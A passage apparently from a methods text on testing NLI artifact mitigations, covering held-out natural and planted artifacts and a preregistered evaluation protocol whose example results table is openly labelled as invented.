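A natural artifact stops being held out once researchers know about it. HANS was a surprise in 2019, but researchers who design NLI mitigations now know that reviewers will expect a HANS score. Keeping a benchmark's test data secret delays this, but repeated submissions still reveal which methods do well.

To get around this problem, an outside group could search for new artifacts automatically after the method is final, using the discovery stage of *UNMASK*. In this stage, a language model proposes patterns as short programs, and a statistical test keeps those that predict a label. On MNLI, however, this mostly found known artifacts, including three variants of word overlap. These variants would be poor held-out tests for a mitigation that targets word overlap, and the search would miss any artifact that no short program can detect.

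*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether models that answer questions about images can generalise beyond the spurious correlations they have already seen. The paper acknowledges that its early curation steps, which rely on GPT-4o alone, may favour artifacts close to that model's training data. A later check with altered examples should remove some of the false positives. The benchmark uses only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test artifacts in free-form answers.

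A planted artifact is easier to keep secret, because someone can draw a new one at random for every evaluation.

### A complete protocol

The following protocol is for testing a new mitigation that reweights MNLI examples to counter a BERT-sized model's reliance on word overlap. Before training any model, the researchers write down the data splits, seeds, comparisons and decision rule, and deposit the plan somewhere that records the date.

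| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| 372,702 MNLI training pairs | Training |
| The other 20,000 MNLI training pairs | Choosing settings |
| MNLI matched development set | Final in-distribution test |
| HANS | Final test of the targeted artifact |
| SNLI-hard | Final test of a held-out natural artifact |
| MNLI with a planted word | Final test of a held-out artificial artifact |
| SICK and SciTail | Final test on other datasets |

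**Tuning.** The researchers try 20 settings each for ordinary training and the mitigation. For each, they choose the setting with the best accuracy, averaged over the labels, on tuning pairs with at least 80% overlap. Accuracy on all 20,000 tuning pairs must not fall by more than a point. They don't report the tuning scores as results. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, validation scores overestimated the test scores of all the corrected models.

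A mitigation can be tested on an artifact planted after its settings are final. A colleague who did not develop the method draws a word and a label at random, then makes three versions of the training data. In the first, the word appears in 30% of the hypotheses, and 90% of those hypotheses have the drawn label. The second lowers the 90% to 60%, and the third keeps the 90% but puts the word in only 5% of the hypotheses. The test uses every MNLI development pair that has the drawn label or one other fixed label, both with and without the word. Reliance on the word is the average increase in the model's probability for the drawn label when the word is added, with the two groups of pairs weighted equally.

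The researchers train each of ten pretrained MultiBERTs models three times, once with ordinary training, once with the mitigation, and once with a placebo that shuffles the mitigation's weights within each label. This takes 30 runs. Repeating ordinary training and the mitigation on the three planted versions takes another 60, and tuning takes 40. If the ordinary and mitigated scores on HANS each have a standard deviation of 2.56 points across pretrained models and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the gain is about ±1.8 points. The researchers calculate the intervals with the Multi-Bootstrap, resampling whole templates for HANS.

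The mitigation passes if it meets every condition below. It fails if any interval lies entirely on the wrong side of its limit, and any other result is inconclusive. The results in the table are invented and are given in percentage points.

| Change compared with ordinary training | Condition on the 95% interval | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, both halves | Above +2 | +6.1 (4.3 to 7.9) | Yes |
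| HANS, both halves, compared with the placebo | Above 0 | +3.4 (1.5 to 5.3) | Yes |
| HANS, entailment half | Above −5 | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.1) | Yes |
| SNLI-hard | Above −1 | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | Yes |
| Reliance on the planted word, in each version | Below +3 | Worst: +6.8 (4.1 to 9.5) | No |
| SICK and SciTail separately, averaged over labels | Above −1 | Worst: +0.4 (−0.5 to 1.3) | Yes |
| MNLI | Above −1 | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) | Yes |

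The limits are judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and a medical system might need stricter ones. Because a mitigation must meet every condition, adding tests cannot make a false pass more likely. If passing any one of seven independent tests at the 5% level were enough, a useless mitigation would have a 30% chance of passing. However, requiring every condition also makes a good mitigation more likely to fail. One with a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions would have only a 70% chance of meeting them all.

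The mitigation fails here because of the planted word, even though it gained six points on HANS. The researchers can revise it and try again with a newly drawn word. They would also need to replace SNLI-hard, SICK and SciTail if the results on those datasets influenced the revision.
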